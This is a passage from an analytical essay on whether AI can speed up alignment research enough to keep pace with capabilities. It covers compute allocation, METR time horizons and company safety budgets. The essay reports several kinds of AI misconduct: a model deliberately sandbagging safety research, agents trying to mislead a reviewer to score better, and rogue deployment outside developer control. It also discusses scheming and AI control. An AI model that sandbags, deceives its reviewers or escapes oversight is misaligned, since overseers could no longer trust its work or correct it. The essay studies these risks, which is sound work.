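He has heard two arguments for this view. The first is that such science requires an AI that makes plans, understands its own situation and pursues long-term goals, and that any such AI will scheme. The usual reason given is that power helps with almost any long-term goal. The second is that doing serious science will lead an AI to reflect on what it really wants, and that when it finds this differs from what people want, it will decide to disempower them.

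Carlsmith doubts that alignment research requires this sort of AI. The field has a long-term goal, but an individual agent could work on a task that ends the same day, with people approving each step. It is also unclear whether an agent studying the inside of a network needs to know much about the wider world or its own place in it. He also thinks the models of 2025, when he was writing, were quite unlikely to be scheming. If the first automated researchers arrive soon, they will probably have been built in much the same way, so they may not scheme either. This last reason weakens the longer automation takes and the more training methods change.

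It may be hard to keep agents ignorant of their situation. The agents in the August experiment were told the rules that a monitor would enforce, and they sometimes tried to mislead the reviewer. This cheating is worrying, but it is only weak evidence of scheming because the agents were trying to get a better score on the current task.

Carlsmith points out that the view makes strong predictions about which kinds of science people can do with AI that doesn't scheme. Each piece of serious research by an AI that shows no sign of a hidden goal is therefore some evidence against the view, but only weak evidence if the AI is good at hiding its goals.

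He sees three ways to automate alignment research safely despite the possibility of scheming:

- The first AI systems capable of the work might not scheme by default.
- They might scheme by default, but people might detect this and prevent it.
- People might get useful work out of AI systems they do not trust, which Carlsmith finds frightening and would accept only as a temporary measure.

A company could combine these, for instance by having an AI it trusts do research that is hard to check and one it doesn't fully trust run experiments that others can repeat.

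Agents can also do harm without scheming. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, particularly "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside their developer's control. METR has since investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So even a period without a catastrophe can include serious incidents, and companies may have to spend part of that time dealing with them.

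### Why sandbagging could hit alignment research harder

A scheming AI could sabotage its research or deliberately underperform. Carlsmith compares sabotage to a problem a manager might have with an employee. If the manager expects the employee only to make mistakes or try to get a good performance review, ordinary checks will do, but a manager who suspects that the employee wants the company to fail needs much stricter ones. Scientists have a good record of judging one another's work, but they have rarely had to do it while many of their colleagues were trying to deceive them.

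Stricter checks would not be enough to stop sandbagging. A reviewer can confirm that a paper is correct without knowing that its author withheld a much better idea.

There are two reasons to expect more sandbagging in alignment research than in capability research. The first is that an AI with a hidden goal would have a reason to hold back on research that might expose the goal or help people remove it, but might have no such reason to hold back on making models better at programming. It could still sandbag on capability research if it expected to be replaced by a stronger model with different goals, so this difference in motive is plausible but not certain.

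The second reason is that capability research is easier to check. Carlsmith discusses the hypothesis that AI systems will be unable to sandbag (deliberately underperform) on checkable tasks. If developers can tell good work from bad, they can reward the good work in training until the model does about as well as it can. This would protect against sandbagging in most capability research and in the parts of alignment research that can be scored. It would help much less with hard-to-supervise tasks, where a company might mistake sandbagging for a lack of good ideas.

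GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on safety research, which shows that models can sandbag selectively, though they might do so for reasons other than a hidden long-term goal. Because OpenAI caught it, the case is little evidence of how often sandbagging goes unnoticed.

If AI systems weren't scheming, we would have more reason to expect alignment research to keep up with capability research. If AI's research is hard to evaluate in general, that will slow the automation of capability research too, and companies will have a strong commercial incentive to solve the problem. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this argument, but says it applies less well if AI systems deliberately do worse in one field than in another.

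### How quickly AI is improving

Estimates of how long the period might last often start from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a five-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person five hours, though the model might need only twenty minutes.

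METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which has this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is 50 percent. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

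Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about threefold in six months:

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. In six months, that would be about 86 hours, or just over two working weeks. A company that spent those six months aligning its current model could therefore face a considerably more capable one at the end.

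If anyone knew the horizon at which AI became useful for alignment research and the horizon at which it became dangerous, they could calculate the time between them:

length of the period = doubling time × log₂(dangerous horizon / useful horizon)

| Dangerous horizon compared with useful horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 4 months | 7 months |
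| 4 times as long | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10 times as long | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times as long | 24 months | 47 months |

The seven-month rate is METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025. Nobody knows which row of the table is right, and there may be no single dangerous horizon. Besides the length of the software tasks it can complete, an AI's ability to take over depends on how well it can hack and manipulate people, its motives, and the precautions against it. But even a tenfold gap would last only about a year at the current rate.

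The individual horizons are also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explained the consequences in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

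The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounting for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. A systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same amount would not affect the length of the period between useful and dangerous AI, because that depends only on the ratio of the horizons. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, however, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out this bias, which would affect the result.

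The choice of starting date makes a larger difference. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole trend, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within that range.

There is also evidence that the horizons overstate what AI can do in ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents perform on the company's own work. Without human help, they completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That would suggest a horizon of a few hours rather than a day or more. Results also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

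Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is large and growing. He used general benchmark scores to estimate the METR horizons of models at OpenAI and Google, then compared the estimates with the companies' internal data. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

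Part of the gap may come from how Naam converted the scores, and four months of data is not much. But METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so we should expect some gap. If Naam is right, the period could last longer than the table suggests, and agents would be less useful during it.

### How much research fits into six months

Having six months of useful AI is not the same as having six months of fully automated research. Some of the work will still proceed at human speed, and that part soon determines the pace of the whole. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the same problem in 1967 for computers that split a calculation among many processors. His formula is now known as Amdahl's law:

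speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work, measured by the time it used to take, that AI can automate, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a project used to take 100 days and AI does half of it 50 times as fast. The automated half now takes one day, but the other half still takes 50, so the project takes 51 days, a speed-up of about 2. If AI automates 90 percent of the work at the same speed, the project takes 11.8 days, a speed-up of about 8.5.

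| Share automated | Speed-up if AI is 50 times as fast | Progress in six months, at the old pace | Speed-up if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1 year | 2 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 1.6 years | 3.3 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 4.2 years | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 17 years | 100 |

With half the work automated, six months would yield about a year of progress. With 90 percent automated, it would yield about four years, which is as long as OpenAI's Superalignment team gave itself to solve the problem. Once AI is fast, automating more kinds of work helps much more than making the AI faster. Hobbhahn hopes for a century's worth of research in less than a year, which would require a speed-up of more than 100 times. That is impossible if even 1 percent of the work stays at human speed.

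Sandbagging would do the most damage if it reduced the share of research that AI could automate. With 90 percent automated, an AI that secretly worked at a fifth of its full speed would reduce the overall speed-up from 8.5 times to 5.3 times. If the AI instead gave bad answers on the hardest tasks, people would have to take those tasks back. If that left only half the work automated, the speed-up would fall to 2 times.

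Amdahl's law assumes that the work does not change and that its parts happen one after another. Both assumptions could be wrong. People may need longer to review research once agents produce far more of it. If the remaining 10 percent of the work took twice as long, the speed-up would fall from 8.5 to 4.6, and six months would yield 2.3 years of progress. But if people could review one study while agents worked on the next, the speed-up could approach 10.

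A company could also shift its research heavily toward whatever AI does well. It might complete decades' worth of scored experiments in six months while making only a year's progress on deciding what the results imply. The average speed-up would then look impressive even if the company still lacked the research it needed most.

The share of the work that AI can automate would probably grow during this period. If AI automated half the work for the first three months and 90 percent for the next three, the company would make about 2.6 years of progress. More than four-fifths of it would come in the second three months, when the AI would also be closest to being dangerous. Carlsmith suggests that, for the same reason, a slowdown could be worth more during this period than before it.

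### Measuring the speed-up so far

The most detailed measurement is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate is based partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

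Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

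If the overall pace of AI progress doubles, that implies AI has sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose that each of these used to make training three times as effective every year, for a combined gain of nine times. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, which is a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). If computing power still contributes only three times, better methods have to contribute 27 times (3 × 3 × 3), so researchers have to make three years of progress at the old pace in one year.

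Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

pace of finding better methods = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Finding better methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour if computing power stays the same. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times to allow for uncertainty. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. She calls this guess very uncertain, but it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

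Self-reported speedups are weak evidence. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Models have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

Counting code can overstate productivity gains. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Some of the extra code may be wordy or of little use. Even if it were all valuable, by Amdahl's law an engineer who spent half the day coding and then became eight times as fast at it would finish the whole job only 1.8 times as fast.

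Estimates have also changed quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated that its own speed-up was at least 1.5 times. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The evidence for sustained acceleration comes largely from unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

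METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra warns that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, the doubling time would keep shrinking, and every period in the table would be too long.

### Will alignment research keep up?

Faster research does not help alignment if AI speeds up capability research just as much, because dangerous systems then arrive sooner. The effect on the amount of alignment research done in the period is:

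alignment research done = length of the period at the old pace × (alignment speed-up / capability speed-up)

If AI would have taken twelve months to go from useful to dangerous at the old pace, doubling the pace of capability progress would shorten that period to six months. If alignment research became 8.5 times as fast, researchers would do 51 months' worth of work in that time. If it became only twice as fast, they would do twelve months' worth, the same as if AI had sped up neither kind of research.

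Feedback is easier to get in capability research than in alignment research. Researchers can often judge a new method by its benchmark score or by how well the model predicts text. Companies can also use such scores to train research agents, which is harder when success is slow to confirm or difficult to define. This is a good reason to expect agents to automate a larger share of capability research, as the forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum predicts. If they automated 90 percent of capability research and only half of alignment research, Amdahl's law would give speed-ups of 8.5 and 2 times, respectively.

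Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, as the half-hour training runs in August did. A company that suddenly has ten times as much research labour cannot build ten times as many data centres to match, so a shortage of computing power would hold back capability research more than alignment research.

Cotra's model can show how much this might matter. If labour and computing power are equally important, ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as fast. If labour is so much more important in alignment that its exponent is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same increase makes research 6.3 times as fast:

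10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 and 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3

The 0.8 is invented, but the direction of the effect is plausible. Overall capability progress would speed up by even less than 3.2 times, because it also depends on how fast companies can add computing power for training. Unlike Amdahl's law, this model sets no fixed limit on the speedup, because it assumes that more labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing better experiments.

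The advantage could shrink as alignment problems get harder. If ordinary pretraining produces models that scheme, Carlsmith expects that researchers would have to experiment with pretraining itself, which could quickly become expensive. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have said that finding every feature in one of the company's 2024 models might take much more computing power than training the model did. Long experiments would also limit the speed-up. If waiting for them took up 30 percent of a project's time and nobody could shorten them, the project could never go more than about 3.3 times faster, however clever the agents were.

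In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could greatly accelerate the development of new models as early as 2027, and that methods for understanding and monitoring them might not keep pace, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, 2026). None of the published measurements gives a separate speed-up for alignment research, so they cannot show whether he is right.

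## Compute, staff and money for automated safety work

Even when AI can do alignment research, a company will have to assign agents to it that could otherwise be improving products, give them compute for experiments, and pay people to check the results. Nobody knows how companies will divide these resources when their agents are much more capable than today's, so most of the evidence comes from how they treat safety work now.

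### Will companies assign AI as they assign people?

In April 2025, Michael Dickens, who writes independently about AI risk, predicted that AI companies would use nearly all of their human-level AI to speed up capability research. Only a small percentage of their human researchers work on alignment. Dickens argued that if it will make sense to put most human-level AI on alignment, it should also make sense to put most human researchers on it today, which companies don't do. If a rival were a few months behind, they could also use competition as an excuse, as they do now.

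A company could reply that today's models are far from dangerous, and that it should change its priorities when AI reaches human level because the danger will be closer then. Dickens accepts that a perfectly altruistic company might advance capabilities now and switch to safety at the critical time. He would find it easier to believe that real companies will do this if they were already behaving less recklessly.

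A sudden switch to alignment research would be much more practical with AI agents than with people. A company can't easily turn a specialist in chip efficiency into an alignment researcher, and the specialist may not want to change, but it could reassign ten thousand agents in an afternoon. It could also reverse that decision just as quickly.

One commenter on Dickens's argument wondered why a company would want to spend any particular share on alignment. Perhaps it will fund alignment only to the extent that misalignment visibly holds back its other work. Companies would then pay to stop prompt injection, because customers won't trust an agent that is vulnerable to it. They would have much less commercial reason to look for scheming in a model that seems to behave well. Companies might therefore fund a good deal of research on scored problems and underfund hard-to-supervise tasks.

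### Would a small share be enough?

Another commenter accepted that the share of resources spent on alignment might not rise but doubted that it had to. If a company spends 5 percent of its resources on alignment both now and once it has human-level AI, its alignment workforce will have grown enormously, which might be enough to keep up with capability research. Dickens agrees that 5 percent could be enough but thinks it probably won't be.

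The case for a small share is stronger if alignment research lacks labour more than compute. Some theoretical work, for instance, needs almost no compute. Dickens answers that Anthropic says it has to build frontier systems to do safety research on them, which suggests the company doesn't expect theory to get very far.

Labour and compute also limit each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt that resembles Cotra's:

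pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose AI multiplies a company's research labour by 100, its compute stays the same, and alignment keeps 5 percent of both. If this formula held for both alignment and capability research, each would become about 12.6 times as fast, and alignment would not gain on capability research. If alignment depended more on labour, with invented exponents of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, it would become about 40 times as fast, or about 3.2 times the speedup in capability research.

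If the company also raises alignment's share of labour and compute from 5 to 50 percent, alignment research becomes another ten times as fast, while capability research slows to about half its previous pace. The speed of alignment research relative to capability research therefore rises by a further factor of 19. In this example, the reallocation matters far more than the labour advantage. The real benefit would probably be smaller than in the model, because ten times as many agents will duplicate some of one another's work.

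Tadepalli also argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. A safety team with thousands of new agents would want more compute for the same reason, and would have to compete for it with the rest of the company.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to set aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for automated safety work.

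For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team, who all said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Kahn's sources said the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Leike wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

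Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent OpenAI had promised. One source said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little for three years without breaking its promise.

*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of a later New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, often on the oldest hardware. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote the investigation, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Their figure fits what Kahn's sources said, though some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

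Internal politics also seem to have mattered. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said the problems existed from the start. The team had about 25 people left when OpenAI dissolved it and reassigned them. Other researchers left the company that year, and in August Fortune (2024) named eight, including co-founder John Schulman.

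Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would soon have become a small one, because 20 percent of the compute secured by mid-2023 is a fixed amount. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates OpenAI's total compute in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. This table assumes that the pledge covered a fifth of the 2023 total and that the team could use all of it at once:

| Year | OpenAI's compute (H100 equivalents) | The pledged amount as a share |
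|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1.2% |

OpenAI's pledge may have been larger, since "secured" could include chips it had ordered but not yet received. But a pledge meant to last through very fast growth has to be a share of current compute, with a rule for measuring it and someone outside the team who can enforce it.

### What the companies report in 2026

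Anthropic has given the clearest recent figure. In September, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three measures, including how the company divides its compute. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in one week in July. Within the research that AI itself carried out, safety's share was about 12 percent.

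Anthropic calls these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the compute for classifiers that screen users' requests. The company also says safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute understates the share of effort. But Anthropic produced the figures itself, from a single week, and decided what counted as safety. It plans to let outside evaluators check such numbers.

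The 12 percent is some evidence against Dickens's prediction, since safety makes up a larger share of Anthropic's AI-run research than of its research as a whole. But that may only be because the AI-run share excludes the largest training experiments, which are mostly about capabilities. Either way, most of the work is not safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. Whether 6 percent is substantial depends on the total. For a company with a million H100 equivalents for research, 6 percent would be 60,000, or about three times OpenAI's entire 2023 pledge as estimated above.

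OpenAI does not seem to have published a comparable share for safety research. In August, it said that new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This overhead comes from watching OpenAI's existing models and is separate from the old pledge. Monitoring doesn't produce new alignment techniques, although its records could be useful to researchers.

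The overhead does show that OpenAI will accept a considerable burden when danger is visible. The new measures also include more alignment research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for them: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. This supports the companies' reply to Dickens that their priorities will change as the danger grows, but it is less reassuring about dangers that produce no incident beforehand.

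The evidence for Google DeepMind is only indirect. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates each company's share from its publications, using a Gemini model to judge from each title whether the work is about safety. According to the paper, the companies shouldn't be compared directly, because DeepMind's list is an index of papers while the other two lists come from the companies' websites, where they choose what to feature. DeepMind's share probably reflects how its researchers spend their time better than the other companies' shares do. But companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret, so counting publications probably overstates safety's share of the work.

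The largest AI companies have also weakened important safety commitments, according to a Future of Life Institute report covered in July by Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each.

### Where extra compute could come from

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors verify these disclosures, and that companies then move compute away from capability research. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises other research, which includes safety, from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute would go to serving customers.

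A company could also take the compute from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources using an economic model in which a company divides its growing compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed.

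Taking compute from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability, but customers wait longer for better models and the world spends longer at each level of risk. Gan finds that the better source depends on how much customers would gain from reaching the end of this period of rapid progress. If they would gain a lot, delay does more harm and the compute should come from customers, but if they would gain less, some should come from capability research too.

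In Gan's main scenario, a company takes compute from customers and spends heavily on safety early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent, depending on the assumed risk at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Gan also finds that committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

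These numbers depend on the assumption that more compute for safety research reliably makes AI safer, and much of the debate is about whether it does. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, doubling the compute might mostly produce more research that nobody can judge. But in the model, a company that feels unable to slow its capability research could still do more safety research by using a little less compute to serve customers, which answers one common objection.

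### Funding outside the companies

Money from governments and foundations is small by comparison. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a wiki page, puts worldwide spending on AI safety at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, against more than $100 billion for capabilities. The safety total depends heavily on what counts as safety, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

Some of the outside money pays for work on automation itself. The British government, for example, funded Bowkis and colleagues' critique. Carlsmith cites a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, to illustrate research that people can check by experiment.

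Supporters of an independent organisation for automated safety research think grantmakers, governments and computing companies could together provide several million dollars' worth of extra compute. At $22 per agent-hour, the cost in Anthropic's April experiment, $5 million would buy about 227,000 agent-hours, 284 times as many as the whole experiment used. A foundation could therefore pay for a very large programme of work on small models and scored problems, but not for many experiments on the scale of frontier training.

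### Training data, engineering and access

A computer can grade millions of attempts at a programming task, but much alignment research needs human graders. If 100 alignment experts each spent ten hours a week grading research proposals, at one hour per proposal, they would produce 1,000 grades a week. This would take up a quarter of their working time.

The experts would also disagree about many of the grades. Carlsmith notes that people in the field differ on which existing research is good, so a company that wants AI at the level of top experts has to decide whose opinion counts. It could train a model to imitate a particular researcher whom people trust. But even a very productive researcher writes a limited amount, and the model couldn't train directly on the thinking behind that writing. Carlsmith thinks a company can solve most resource shortages by spending more, but that a shortage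 of data might be more fundamental.

The tedious engineering is easier to buy. Somebody has to connect the agents to the right tools, build an interface that lets people follow the agents' work, and fix the many small problems that come up in reinforcement learning. Companies do this routinely for programming agents because they can sell them, but a safety team may have to do it for alignment agents with a handful of engineers. Advocates of an independent organisation once estimated that setting everything up could take more than two years. Better programming agents have probably shortened that considerably, but the delay would be serious if useful AI and dangerous AI were only a year apart. Building the system early would also let people use each new model as soon as they had access to it.

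Outsiders often don't have that access, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all. This has begun to change for evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The groups work on site in a secure environment, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic has started a similar arrangement. But an outside laboratory that wanted to run thousands of copies of a model on its own research, rather than inspect the model, would still need the company's permission and a large amount of its compute.

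### The cost of checking

Cheap agents don't make alignment research cheap if people have to check it. Suppose an agent spends two hours on a piece of research at $22 an hour, and an expert spends one hour checking it at $150, the hourly rate for human participants in Anthropic's August experiment:

total cost = 2 × $22 + 1 × $150 = $194

Checking makes up 77 percent of the total cost. Halving the price of agents would save 11 percent, and even free agents would save only 23 percent. Halving checking time would save 39 percent. With checking included, $5 million pays for about 52,000 agent-hours instead of 227,000.

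The shortage of experts is a tighter constraint than the expense. A thousand agents working around the clock produce 168,000 agent-hours a week. If every two agent-hours take one hour to check, a company would need 2,100 full-time experts to check their work. A team of 25, the Superalignment team's final size, could check the work of only about 12 agents and would have no time for anything else.

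Scored problems need far less than one hour of checking for every two agent-hours, because a company could have experts read only the few methods that did best. A hard-to-supervise task might need far more, since a reviewer could spend a week on an argument and still be unsure. A company could reduce human checking by sampling one result in ten or having other agents do most of the review. Both make agents more useful, but sampling misses rare errors, and AI reviewers may share the mistakes of the agents they review.

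A company that puts nearly all of an enlarged safety budget into compute may end up with a lot of unread research. It might do better to hire and train reviewers, or to develop methods that let them check more work per hour. Training experts takes years, so the company would have to start well before the agents are ready.

### When a larger safety budget buys more safety

Shlegeris often thinks about these decisions with what he calls the safety-usefulness tradeoff model, which he explains in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A developer can make its AI safer by giving up some usefulness, such as speed or performance, but is only able or willing to give up so much. People who want more safety can invent techniques that provide more safety for the same sacrifice, or they can get the developer to accept a larger sacrifice, which Shlegeris calls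 increasing its safety budget.

He applies the model to two kinds of developer. One is reasonable but rushed. It agrees with the safety researchers about the risks but has to keep going because, for instance, it thinks a rival's success would be disastrous. The other cares much less about the risks but will make some concessions, perhaps because valuable employees might quit. The model works well in the second case if those employees can choose the concessions, since they will ask for whatever reduces risk most relative to how much it burdens the company. Because they work there, they can also see whether the company keeps its word.

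Here is an invented example. A company faces a 20 percent risk of disaster and will accept a 10 percent slowdown in its work to reduce it. The risk reductions simply add up:

| Measure | Slowdown | Reduction in risk | Approval from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor all AI agents | 2% | 4 points | 2 |
| Audit models during training | 5% | 5 points | 3 |
| Have a separate team repeat key experiments | 8% | 5 points | 1 |
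| Block embarrassing answers | 8% | 1 point | 10 |

If the company wants as much safety as possible, it chooses monitoring and audits, and the risk falls to 11 percent. If agents then reduce the slowdown caused by repeating experiments from 8 percent to 3 percent, the company can accept that slowdown too, and the risk falls to 6 percent. It could get the same result without the new technique by accepting a 15 percent slowdown.

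The model fails when a company acts to satisfy outsiders who judge safety differently. If the company in the example wants as much approval as possible, it spends its 10 percent on monitoring and blocking embarrassing answers, and the risk falls only to 15 percent. Making it cheaper to repeat experiments changes nothing, because outsiders give little credit for it. Accepting a 15 percent slowdown still helps because the company adds audits, but the risk falls to 10 percent instead of 6.

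Shlegeris thinks situations like this may be more important than the ones his model describes. Employees may be angry about something that hardly affects the risk. Outside assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience. Legislators have to choose measures in advance, partly by what an inspector can verify, while companies lobby to change them. A law that simply limited the yearly risk of an AI takeover would avoid much of this, but he doesn't expect one to work. He expects companies to impose a risk of roughly 10 or 20 percent a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company was found to meet the limit, he would suspect the assessment was wrong.

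Amodei (2026) is more hopeful about outside pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. By his account, once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see and understand. Such pressure is less likely to get a company to pay for a better way of combining correlated evidence about scheming.

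Shlegeris concludes that safety researchers should sometimes prefer a technique that outsiders will demand and can verify over one that is better in theory. He has favoured AI control (ways to use AI safely even if it is scheming) partly because outsiders can test it more reliably than they can test alignment.

By that standard, a minimum share of compute for safety research is a good demand. It is easy to explain, and Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But an auditor can confirm how many processors a project used far more easily than whether the project was safety research. A company that had to reach 20 percent could take the work it already does to make its products more reliable and relabel it as safety research. Anthropic's rule of excluding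 work that also improves capabilities would prevent most of this, but it would also exclude some research that makes AI safer.

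## Lead time, slowdowns and agreements between rivals

A company can decide by itself how much compute its safety researchers get, but how long it can pause without losing its lead depends largely on its rivals. If it stops making its AI more capable, the others carry on until one of them overtakes it. The time this takes is the company's lead time, which is usually short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

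A company that uses its lead for safety deliberately slows down while it is still ahead. Suppose a company with a four-month lead stops scaling up for three months and puts its agents on alignment research. It gets three months of research, but its lead shrinks to one month. It can use those three months only once, so it also has to choose when to pause.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains why a company that wants a slowdown might still refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if they build it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower that chance. If everybody slowed down, it might rise above 80 percent, so the leaders could sincerely ask for rules that would slow their own company too.

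But several companies can each believe they are the one with the 80 percent chance. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a guess that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the danger and go ahead anyway, perhaps because each considers himself the lesser evil. The group does not expect the leading company to be far ahead or to slow down unilaterally.

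### Greenblatt's five plans

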